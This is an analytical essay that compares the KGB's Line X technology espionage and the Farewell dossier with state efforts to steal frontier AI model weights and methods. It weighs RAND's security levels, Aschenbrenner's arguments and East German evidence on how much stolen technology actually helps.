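# Soviet Line X espionage as a precedent for state theft of frontier AI model weights

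## What Line X was and what the Farewell documents revealed

Line X was the group of KGB officers who collected Western science and technology from posts in Soviet embassies and trade missions abroad. From 1970 they were part of a state programme to acquire designs, documents and machines that Soviet industry could not yet produce. In 1981 a Soviet officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell exposed the programme. Some writers now expect governments to target the leading AI companies in the same way. Others doubt how far the Soviet case applies to AI, so it matters what the Soviet collectors took, how they took it, and how good the evidence is.

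A state might want to steal an AI company's model weights and its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a finished AI model. A thief who copies the large file that holds them and has enough suitable computers can run the model without having paid to train it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building better systems. Soviet collectors had rough counterparts of both on their lists: finished devices to take apart and copy, and papers in which Western engineers explained how they had designed and made such devices.

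### Why Moscow reorganised collection in 1970

By 1970, Soviet engineers had been copying foreign technology for decades. After the Second World War they copied the American B-29 bomber and the Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine, and Soviet spies had already delivered secrets of the atomic bomb. According to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), the need for foreign technology had become urgent by 1970. Soviet pure science was strong, and the space programme showed real originality in rocket engineering, but managers struggled to turn laboratory results into products. Quality control was poor, and Soviet computers and microelectronics trailed Western standards by more than a decade. Gus Weiss handled technology transfer on the staff of the US National Security Council and took part in the American response, so he had a stake in the story.

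The Council of Ministers and the Communist Party's Central Committee responded in 1970 by creating Directorate T inside the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) traces it to a department that had existed since 1963, so the change mainly raised that department's status. The fullest public account of the directorate is a Pentagon white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), which estimated that it had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad as Line X. Most had scientific training and worked under cover as science attachés or trade officials. The largest groups were in Bonn, Cologne, London, New York, Tokyo and Vienna, and in Paris until France expelled them in 1983.

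Détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s, helped Line X. It brought joint commissions on subjects such as computers and nuclear energy, and from 1972 Soviet specialists visited American firms and laboratories. The Soviets had less scope to buy technology legally. In March 1974 President Nixon approved export guidelines, based on a study that Weiss had run, which kept the most powerful American computers from the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers then had to build such machines themselves, with whatever help Line X could supply.

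### How a request became a collection requirement

The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, was at the centre of the system and brought together the heads of the main defence manufacturing ministries. It supervised the development of all Soviet weapons, and it also took orders for Western technology and arranged for them to be filled. The Office of the Secretary of Defense published three sample orders, and one of them, from the early 1980s, shows the whole cycle.

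Engineers under the Ministry of the Electronics Industry wanted an American machine, made by Fairchild, for testing computer memory chips. Their ministry passed the request to the VPK, which turned such requests into collection requirements, or approved orders for a named document or piece of equipment. Each requirement listed the ministry that wanted the item, its priority and the maximum to be spent, often the firm that had it, and sometimes a person's name. The money came from a national fund of about half a billion rubles a year, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. Approved sums included more than 200,000 rubles for research papers on American missile defence and more than 1.25 million for a torpedo.

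The VPK then chose who should collect. It assigned the chip tester to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB. Other orders went to the GRU, which is Soviet military intelligence, to the Academy of Sciences, or to one of two state committees that dealt with foreign scientists and firms. The KGB and GRU passed some of their orders to the East German, Polish, Hungarian and other allied services. When material arrived in Moscow, the State Committee for Science and Technology processed it and tracked whether the ministries were absorbing it. The ministries evaluated the material and estimated in rubles how much research it had saved them. The VPK compiled those figures into a yearly report for the head of government and the Central Committee, with copies to the collectors' headquarters. The collectors obtained the chip tester, and Soviet engineers copied its design, reportedly saving several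 hundred man-years of work.

Line X was one of several collectors, and perhaps not the best, though the whole affair now bears its name. The Pentagon estimated that the GRU met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for five important ministries, including those for missiles, radar and nuclear weapons. Soviet and allied intelligence services together met 60 to 70 percent of all the requirements that were fulfilled, and about 90 percent of those that Soviet evaluators judged most significant. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified, although companies or export rules restricted some of them. NASA papers and the US Commerce Department's technical database were favourite sources.

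### The methods

Line X collected some technology by putting its own people into official Soviet delegations. Weiss writes that about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. On another occasion, the leading figures of the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to visit the Uranus Liquid Crystal Watch Company of Mineola, Long Island. Three days before the visit, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, too late for the Defense Department to object. Line X had read the regulations, and the request was legal.

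Soviet officials also used business negotiations to acquire technology. In 1973 they offered to buy 50 Lockheed transport aircraft if the company, then short of money, would build and equip a modern aircraft factory complex in the Soviet Union. They made Boeing a similar offer and used the rivalry between the two companies to draw out technical data.

When a sale was illegal, collectors used companies that existed only on paper. Weiss recalls one that Line X set up solely to buy an embargoed computer. The Commerce Department found out, and officials intercepted the container, filled it with sandbags, and added a rude note. The CIA's secret February 1982 report, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications*, also describes dummy companies that bought equipment for making microelectronics. They shipped it from country to country to hide its destination,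 sometimes with the knowledge of individuals at the supplier.

Recruited insiders were another source. The CIA report describes an agent at the overseas subsidiary of an American firm who, over five years in the 1970s, handed over almost $25 million worth of embargoed hardware and tens of thousands of pages of technical papers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense names others. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. James Harper, an electronics engineer with no access of his own, sold missile defence papers that he got through his girlfriend, later his wife, who had access to them at a California contractor.

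### Machines in bulk

The VPK programme collected documents and single samples. If Soviet industry needed production equipment in quantity, such as fifty chip furnaces for a factory, it used what the Pentagon called the trade diversion programme, which the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services appear to have run separately from the VPK programme. In one year of the early 1970s, the equipment acquired this way included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 diffusion furnaces. Over about ten years, the trade diversion programme delivered more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, and it probably spent far more on purchases than the VPK programme did.

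The people who did this work were mostly traders. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had identified more than 300 firms involved, in over 30 countries. A typical middleman agreed a fee or commission in Moscow, where Western police could not watch, and then arranged the front companies, the shipping and the servicing of the machines himself. He cared little whether his customer was a trade official or an intelligence officer. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75 firms, and between 1978 and 1983 he delivered equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In his best-known deal, late in 1983, he tried to ship seven large American VAX computers through South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the cargo.

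The two programmes overlapped, since ministries sometimes requested the same product through both, but they called for different defences. Counterintelligence and company security had some chance of stopping a spy sent to collect specific items, while customs officers were more useful against a broker with a false export licence.

### What the figures are worth

The best-known figures on the VPK programme cover the five-year plan of 1976 to 1980. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, collectors fully met over 3,500 requirements in those years and obtained more than 400,000 technical documents and more than 30,000 pieces of equipment. Soviet industry used about 20 percent of the documents and about 50 percent of the equipment to improve its military projects. The ministries put the saving in research costs at 1.4 billion rubles. They claimed that documents on the radar of the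 American F-18 fighter alone saved five years of development time and over a thousand man-years of research.

Soviet managers reported all the savings figures themselves. A ministry that claimed large benefits could expect to receive more material, and the claims also made the collectors look good, so nobody involved had much reason to lower a figure. The Pentagon's analysts wrote that such managers tended to inflate savings, but judged these figures conservative because the ministries probably left out capital costs. That may be right, but the Pentagon was using the same white paper to argue for tighter export controls, and a large estimate of the loss supported that case.

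The VPK's fund of half a billion rubles a year comes to roughly 2.5 billion over five years, against 1.4 billion saved. This comparison probably understates the programme's value, because the VPK set the money aside for possible purchases and probably did not spend all of it, and because time may have mattered more to Soviet designers than rubles. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a boast that KGB defectors attribute to Line X officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997), that what they brought in was sometimes worth more than the entire KGB's annual budget.

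Two sources appear to disagree about the success rate. Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-fourths of its collection requirements, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that collectors met, fully or in part, about one-third of VPK requirements each year. The figures could both be right, because the one-third is an annual rate and unmet requirements stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the open requirements every year and carried over the rest, then after three years they would have met 1 − (2/3)³ of the original batch, or about 70 percent, which is within Weiss's range. Weiss's figure also covers only Line X, while the Defense figure covers all collectors.

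Weiss does not show how he got his number, however, and he may have misremembered the Pentagon's similar estimate that intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the requirements *met*. The one-third rate is more clearly defined and safer to quote.

### No evidence, no sources

Before 1981 a few officials in Washington suspected that the odd visits and purchases were part of a system, but they could not persuade those in charge of intelligence priorities to pursue the matter. Weiss lists the answers he and his colleagues received: there was no evidence of a grand design, it was "not usual Soviet practice", and there were no requirements, no interest and no sources. American agencies had not asked anyone to collect information on technology theft, so they had almost no sources on it, and the lack of reports then became a reason not to ask. Under President Carter the CIA did begin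 to report that Western computers were ending up in the Soviet defence industry, but Carter's government-wide study of technology transfer mentioned clandestine collection only briefly.

Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer and KGB officer who had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970. After returning to Moscow, he came to evaluate the material that Line X officers sent home from all over the world. He had grown disillusioned with Soviet life, and one French officer thought that he also resented his stalled career. He offered his services to the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service, through a French businessman he knew. From the spring of 1981 he gave the DST about 4,000 KGB documents covering the programme's goals, its results and the items it still wanted. He also supplied the names of more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations and over 100 leads to people they had recruited.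 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov at the Ottawa summit in July 1981.

The documents proved that the programme existed, but officials still disagreed about how much it mattered. Former Reagan officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that many in government continued to believe Soviet industry was too clumsy to catch up, whatever it stole. One recalled that the FBI thought others were overstating the losses. American universities and companies also resisted new restrictions.

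Vetrov spied for less than two years. Early in 1982, or in November by the magazine's account, he stabbed his mistress in Moscow and killed a man who had come upon them. A court sent him to prison for murder, and the KGB discovered only later that he had been leaking its secrets. Weiss dates his execution to 1983 and Oleson to January of that year. January looks too early, because former KGB officers told the magazine that the service uncovered his spying in the autumn of 1983 and most likely executed him at the end of that year. Other biographical accounts give 23 January 1985, which is the most precise date and allows more time for a prison term, an investigation and a second trial.

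### Expulsions and doctored goods

The allies used Vetrov's list to expel Soviet intelligence officers. Weiss counts about 200 officers and sources expelled or compromised, and says that Line X operations in Europe collapsed, a mortal blow to Soviet collection. Oleson gives 47 expulsions from France and about 150 from other countries, plus another 200 officers whom the KGB hurriedly withdrew. In September 1985, however, the Pentagon still described the Soviet programme as growing vigorously. It said that collection requirements were rising by about 15 percent a year and that more than 5,000 were on course to be met in the plan then ending. The Pentagon's data largely predated the expulsions, which may explain the difference, or one side may have overstated its case.

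Weiss proposed the other response in January 1982. He suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply some of the items on the Soviet list, altered so that they would pass inspection and fail later. He thought the scheme would work even if it leaked, because the Soviets would then have to distrust everything Line X had collected. Casey liked the idea, and the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried it out with the help of American companies. By Weiss's account, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft.

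The evidence that such an operation took place is fairly strong. The evidence for its results is weaker, since it rests heavily on the word of Weiss, who thought of the operation. Weiss says that the Soviets never detected it. Oleson reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, told the KGB that the Americans were possibly feeding it data on the space shuttle, though Oleson's source is an online documentary. Weiss also says, based on a conversation with a head of NASA, that the Soviet shuttle was a rejected NASA design. But in 1985 the Pentagon had described the Soviet shuttle as very similar to the real American one and credited unclassified NASA documents, which is hard to reconcile with a successful deception.

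The most famous reported result, a 1982 explosion in a Siberian gas pipeline, may never have happened. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had served on Reagan's National Security Council, wrote in a memoir that the CIA had planted faulty control software, which Line X stole from a Canadian supplier. He said that after some months the software drove up the pressure in the pipeline and caused an enormous explosion that American satellites detected. The Washington Post reported his claim in 2004 in *Book reveals sabotage by CIA*, and the story has been popular ever since. Oleson presents it as fact in his main text and mentions the doubts only in his footnotes.

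Those doubts are serious. The political scientist Thomas Rid, whom Oleson quotes, found no 1982 press report confirming the explosion, although reports of other Soviet pipeline accidents did appear in those years. Accounts of the explosion date it anywhere from April to the end of October. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region at the time, told The Moscow Times, in *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, that there had been an explosion but that bad construction caused it. Pchelintsev had his own reasons to say so, but Weiss had no reason to play the episode down, and in 1996 he mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no sabotaged software or explosion. Secrecy might explain the omission. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) reported that requests for the government's records had been filed, but eleven years later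 Oleson wrote that the US government had still released nothing to confirm the story. Until it does, Reed's account of the explosion is one insider's recollection and a poor basis for claims about what sabotage of stolen technology can achieve.

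## The case that AI companies face the same threat with more to lose

Soviet planners turned to theft because their industry trailed the West and export rules kept them from buying the best computers. China's AI developers are in a partly similar position because American export controls limit which chips they can buy. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, Chinese developers who copied American models could get around those controls and benefit from billions of dollars of American research. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a Chinese espionage effort that combines hacking, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. Line X also used insiders and sham collaboration, but it had nothing like today's hacking.

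Hardly anyone has explicitly compared Line X or the Farewell documents with AI espionage, and the comparison is mostly implicit. The best-known argument that states will come for AI companies is in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its security chapter doesn't mention Line X or Farewell, even in the footnotes. The chapter opens with atomic physicists arguing over whether to stop publishing. To show what intelligence services are like, Aschenbrenner recommends *Inside the Aquarium*, a memoir by a GRU defector. A footnote retells a story from the memoir in which trainee spies had to obtain a secret from a Soviet scientist, knowing that the penalty for giving one away was death.

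### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts from Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI could match people at most intellectual work around 2027, and that later, more capable systems would decide military competition between states. Once governments believed this, AI would become the top priority of every intelligence service. China might then commit billions of dollars and thousands of people to infiltrating a handful of American companies.

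AI companies would be guarding model weights, which a thief can copy whole as a single file. Aschenbrenner concedes that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he began writing, would have done little for China. He worries most about the later theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. The thief could immediately use it to build better models, and a country that had been far behind could catch up.

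Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic secrets matter sooner because companies are already working out the methods on which those later models will depend. He estimates that these secrets are equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Better methods, by his estimate, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year, so a two-year lead is equivalent to about 10 times more computing power and a four-year lead to about 100 times more. He estimates that the chip controls perhaps triple Chinese companies' computing costs, so about a year's worth of leaked methods would cancel their effect. The calculation assumes that rivals would not find the same methods themselves or read about them. Aschenbrenner expected both to become less likely because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances.

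He compared the companies' security in 2024 to that of an ordinary start-up. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and researchers discussed their work at San Francisco parties. Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected of the AI companies, rated itself level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He therefore forecast that key methods would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

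Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could learn to resist ordinary economic espionage, since trading firms such as Jane Street keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour's conversation. He thinks a top-priority Chinese operation would be much harder to stop. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China would probably still get the weights even after a private crash programme, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent. Governments can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and call on agencies that know how other states attack.

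Much of the argument depends on that estimate, which is one anonymous person's opinion. The atomic bomb also fits the argument less well than the chapter suggests. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and, with no published figure to check against, turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed their project, so withholding a single number may have mattered a great deal. But the American bomb project later operated under much stricter government secrecy than any AI company does, and Soviet spies still obtained its secrets.

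### RAND's scales of attack and defence

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) tried to work out what protection against such attackers would take. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND used these interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts then rated how feasible each one was, on a scale of 1 to 5, for attackers at five levels of operational capacity. RAND asked them to assume that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, so the scores measure what attackers can do to a poorly defended company.

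RAND matched each level of attacker with a security level, the set of defences a company would need to stop that attacker. Each security level includes the defences of all the levels below it.

| Level | The attacker: resources for one operation | What the defender adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login |
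| OC2 / SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Industry best practice everywhere; weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also employees who turn on the company | Few people with access to weights, narrow software interfaces, an insider-threat programme |
| OC4 / SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
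| OC5 / SL5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

The OC5 operation in the bottom row is very large by Soviet standards. Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, and the VPK's fund came to roughly $1.4 billion a year in 1980 purchasing power, but the Soviet system spread its people and money over thousands of collection requirements. An OC5 operation would be more like all of Directorate T working on a single requirement for years. This is the best reason to think that AI companies face something worse than Line X, because there are few of them and one theft could be worth an enormous effort. But RAND's figures only define a category and are not evidence that any state has mounted an operation of that size against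 an AI company.

The experts disagreed most about these attackers, OC4 and OC5, and largely agreed about OC1 to OC3. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also considered it essential for a company to cut the number of people with access to its weights to a few dozen or fewer, which others thought was neither necessary nor feasible.

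One reason for the spread is that outsiders see few of the attacks. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who counts only the public cases will underestimate the danger. Officials in Washington made that mistake before 1981, when they took the lack of reports about Soviet collection as a sign that little was happening. Still, outsiders can't easily check a warning that rests on secret cases, and a company can't use it to determine whether SL3 is enough.

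### The human methods

RAND's list of ways to steal weights through people has much in common with Line X's methods, though RAND did not make this comparison. Its examples of spying for Moscow include Kim Philby and Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, but no Line X operation.

Bribery is the clearest match, since the Soviet bloc paid engineers at American contractors for documents. What RAND calls an organisational leverage attack, in which a state uses investment or business to extract access from a company, resembles the Soviet offers to buy aircraft from Lockheed and Boeing. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic secrets, discussed below, adds fake suppliers and research partners, which resemble the Soviet dummy companies. It also adds elicitation, in which a spy draws technical details out of someone through friendly conversation. Visiting Soviet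 delegations had plenty of chances to do this. Extortion and training agents to win jobs at the target company match less well, because neither was prominent in the Line X record.

RAND points out that a recruiter does not have to reveal which country he works for. He can pose as anyone and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help a supposed campaign to slow it down, and someone who thinks the company is too secretive might help a supposed campaign for openness. The point may apply especially well to AI companies, because people in the industry hold strong views on both questions. The experts differed widely on how feasible human spying was in general, but they broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

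### A large file and a short conversation

The size of a model's weights helps the defender somewhat, because large files take longer to steal. RAND estimated that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes of storage. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy out a 2-terabyte file in about 4.4 hours. If the company installs hardware that limits all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

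The limit works a little like customs inspection in the Soviet case, where Swedish and West German authorities could seize Richard Mueller's computers because they were bulky and had to cross a border. But a thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the file, or avoid the limit altogether by finding a second copy on a less protected machine. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the limit. Some called it an extremely useful tool that need not get in the way of normal work, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive.

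The limit is useless for protecting algorithmic secrets. A ten-kilobyte note describing a new training method would pass through the 10-megabit connection in about eight thousandths of a second, and an employee could also explain the idea over dinner. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scales to cover these secrets, which RAND calls "algorithmic insights". The team held a workshop with twenty experts, half in person in San Francisco in May 2025 and half by questionnaire, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The resulting list has 44 ways to steal a method, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include elicitation, former employees who take their knowledge with them, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen.

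The experts rated several of these routes as feasible even for amateurs, because they depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or careless departures. They considered spying through people the most serious threat. A company cannot confine a method to one server room, because engineers need to know it and use it in their code and documents.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At SL2 this is an informal habit of telling colleagues only what they need to know. At SL3 the company draws up formal compartments with lists of authorised members. At SL4 encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee would get the secrets of only one. At SL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The Soviet programme lacked such divisions, and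 in the Farewell case Vladimir Vetrov's job alone gave him enough to expose all of it.

### Where companies stand in 2026

There is little public evidence about the companies' present security. In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading developers might already be applying the measures at the lowest security levels. They judged that a normal business could reach SL3, since defence contractors already maintain something similar. For SL4 and SL5, they expected companies to need isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, travel restrictions and possibly state help. These judgements concern the industry as a whole, and the team did not audit any company.

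Andrew Lohn testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026) that AI developers are often relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business depends on giving huge numbers of customers access to their technology. Even Hughes Aircraft, an established defence contractor, lost radar secrets to Polish intelligence. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in the field.

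RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, which implies that the leading companies have not reached it yet. The group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and is meant chiefly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research, the moment Aschenbrenner fears most.

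Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay there in enclaves, each confined to one site and running only code that the company had tested and signed. Hardware would cap the data leaving an enclave, and anything larger would have to travel on encrypted physical drives. The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against stray electronic signals, and nobody could bring in a phone. The company would vet staff in five tiers. Only those in the top tier could enter the secure areas unescorted, and even they would need a second person present.

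Parts of this are not yet possible. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, still rely on the host computer's processor for some protections that the draft proposes building into the AI chip. The bandwidth cap works only if a model is much larger than the output people need from it, and it could rule out training one model across several distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether any private company can vet its own staff well enough.

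That last doubt supports Aschenbrenner's claim that companies will need government help. RAND also expected that full SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. These opinions are hardly independent, though. Aschenbrenner called the RAND report the best public resource on the subject, the SL5 Task Force took its levels from it, and the acknowledgments in both works include some of the same people, among them current or former security chiefs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud.

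### The price of secrecy

Many people in the industry object that strict security would slow American research and forfeit the lead it was meant to protect. Aschenbrenner accepts that it would slow research. A company that slowed down by 10 percent on its own might fall behind its competitors, which is why he thinks companies will not act alone. But he argues that the country would be better off with a lead that grows at 90 percent of full speed than with full-speed research and no lead because rivals steal everything. He also expects the government to crack down eventually, and thinks companies would find it less painful to prepare gradually.

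The comparison is convincing at those extremes, where everything leaks without security and nothing leaks with it, but less so in between. If half of a company's new methods leak, and strict measures reduce this to 30 percent while slowing research by 30 percent, the company produces 70 methods in the time it used to produce 100. It then keeps 49 to itself instead of 50, so strict security has gained it nothing. Nobody has good figures for the leakage or the slowdown, and the experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed sharply over how much the measures at SL4 and SL5 would cost. By 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed the highest levels were both expensive and necessary against the strongest attackers, but were divided over whether a given company's secrets were worth the expense.

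The Pentagon's 1985 white paper listed excessive secrecy among the causes of Soviet dependence on Western technology. Such secrecy prevents engineers in one institute from learning what another has already solved, and strict compartments could do the same inside an AI company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, since AI researchers often have to combine findings from several areas. At SL5, nobody could belong to more than one of the top compartments.

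## The case that stolen technology gains less than it seems to

Strict security is justified only if a thief could do a great deal with what he stole. Soviet collectors brought home huge quantities of Western technology during the 1970s and 1980s, yet Soviet computers were still many years behind when the Cold War ended. Some scholars think this was to be expected, because collecting technology is easier than absorbing it. To absorb it, a state must turn it into working products of its own, which takes engineers, factories and suppliers that spies can't bring home.

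### What Soviet industry did with its acquisitions

Soviet industry could absorb a good deal of foreign technology. Its copy of the Nene engine powered the MiG-15 fighter. Weiss writes that two former members of the Rosenberg ring, Americans who had spied for Moscow in the 1940s, set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. But those two brought their own training, which stolen drawings could not have supplied.

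The documents on the F-18's radar, which Soviet officials credited with saving five years, are probably the strongest evidence that theft helps. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet engineers based new radars on them that let fighters find and attack aircraft flying below, and adopted American signal-processing algorithms. Together with papers on the F-14, the documents also prompted two research projects on a new air-to-air missile and helped engineers specify equipment to counter both aircraft. Soviet designers already knew how to build good fighters, so they could use the papers in their own designs.

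The Pentagon estimated that Western technology could shorten a Soviet weapon project by up to two years if the project was in its later stages, and by up to five if it was in early research. But it observed that the time the Soviet Union needed to field an advanced weapon had stayed about the same. Soviet weapons were becoming more complex, so they might have taken longer without the stolen papers. The papers may also have saved time at the wrong stage, because the Pentagon's analysts placed the main trouble after the research, in design, testing, integration and large-scale production.

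A stolen design did not change conditions in Soviet factories. Philip Hanson, who saw some of the Soviet collection files in the mid-1980s, describes those conditions in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*. Soviet suppliers tended to deliver late, let quality slip and take no responsibility for repairs or spare parts, so factory managers asked for foreign machines whenever they could get permission. Managers regarded an export contract as a punishment, because foreign customers insisted on quality and on-time delivery.

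### Why computers became harder to copy

In the mid-1970s the Ministry of the Radio Industry asked for technical documents on three models of the IBM 370, a large business computer, and for data no older than 1974 on its operating system. The VPK gave the job to the KGB. Soviet engineers copied the architecture and functions of the IBM machines in their own Ryad series, but copying was so slow that each copy was out of date by the time it worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* (1988) summarised a study for the US Congress which found that Soviet engineers took longer to copy the design of an IBM computer than IBM took to develop it.

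Soviet engineers did better at copying early chips. They made a modified version of the Intel 8080A, a simple processor that the American military used in many systems, and gave it a matching part number, KR580IK80A. They also copied a family of Texas Instruments chips and used the copies in missiles and other weapons from the mid-1970s.

In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected that the Soviets would soon find reverse-engineering chips more difficult. To copy a newer chip, an engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they functioned together, and then master the manufacturer's processing steps. A patient engineer with a good microscope might manage the tracing, but could learn much less from a finished chip about the temperatures, timings and purity of materials used to make it. The Pentagon predicted that each copy would take longer and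 require more advanced Western equipment, and that the Soviet lag in microelectronics would grow.

Estimates of that lag vary. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had been 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics and had never built a supercomputer of its own. According to the study for Congress, the American lead was seven to twelve years in mainframes, software and several related fields. The Pentagon predicted a widening gap, but in the same white paper it asserted that the Soviets had recently narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, "particularly microelectronics". That may be true of the chips in some weapons but not of the industry as a whole. None of these estimates measures how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without theft.

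### A better test from East Germany

East Germany's record comes closer to answering that question, because the Stasi, its security ministry, left a database of what its foreign informants had supplied, and West Germany provides a natural comparison. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) analyzes records of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that almost 3,000 informants delivered between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators had tagged each piece with keywords, which the study uses to assign most pieces to 16 industrial sectors.

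For each sector in both Germanies, they calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They found that the gap between the two countries narrowed over the three years after a sector received more stolen information, allowing for the initial gap and for patenting on both sides. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information lowered the ratio of West German to East German productivity by about 7 percent.

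Glitz and Meyersson repeated the test using only the pattern of informants already active in 1970, because the Stasi may have sent more spies into sectors where East Germany was about to catch up anyway. The effect was somewhat larger. They also looked for the same effect in 18 other developed countries, which received none of the information, and found only a weak association in Luxembourg, in the opposite direction.

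Espionage had a modest total effect on the productivity gap between East and West Germany. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry, and by the 2017 estimate it would have been about 3.1 times as productive without espionage. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) more than doubled the estimated effect in the published version. They estimated that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower, which would put West Germany's advantage at about 3.3 times if the starting figure is the same.

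Computers and electronics show the limits best. The sector accounted for about two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to any sector, but East Germany still fell further behind in it. West German productivity in the sector rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson calculated that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage, so theft slowed East Germany's relative decline considerably.

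Espionage also reduced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. On the 2017 figures, if the spying had never happened, extra domestic research would have made up roughly a quarter of the resulting loss. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, particularly in a planned economy, but the pattern agrees with what the historian Kristie Macrakis found in the Stasi's files.

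Macrakis was harsher, concluding that Stasi technology spying was mostly futile as a way of overtaking the West and that East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation, as reported in *The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais, 2008). She argued in *Science and the Stasi* (Macrakis, 2009) that a thief succeeds in the end only by building what he takes into his own research system. East Germany instead grew more dependent on smuggled documents with each one it obtained.

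Macrakis's main example is the one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples, and during 1988 its agents delivered manufacturing information and the technology for the chip. The project used far more spying and smuggled equipment than earlier copies had. Macrakis calls East Germany's computing effort a fiasco, in remarks that OODA Loop quotes from a news report in Science.

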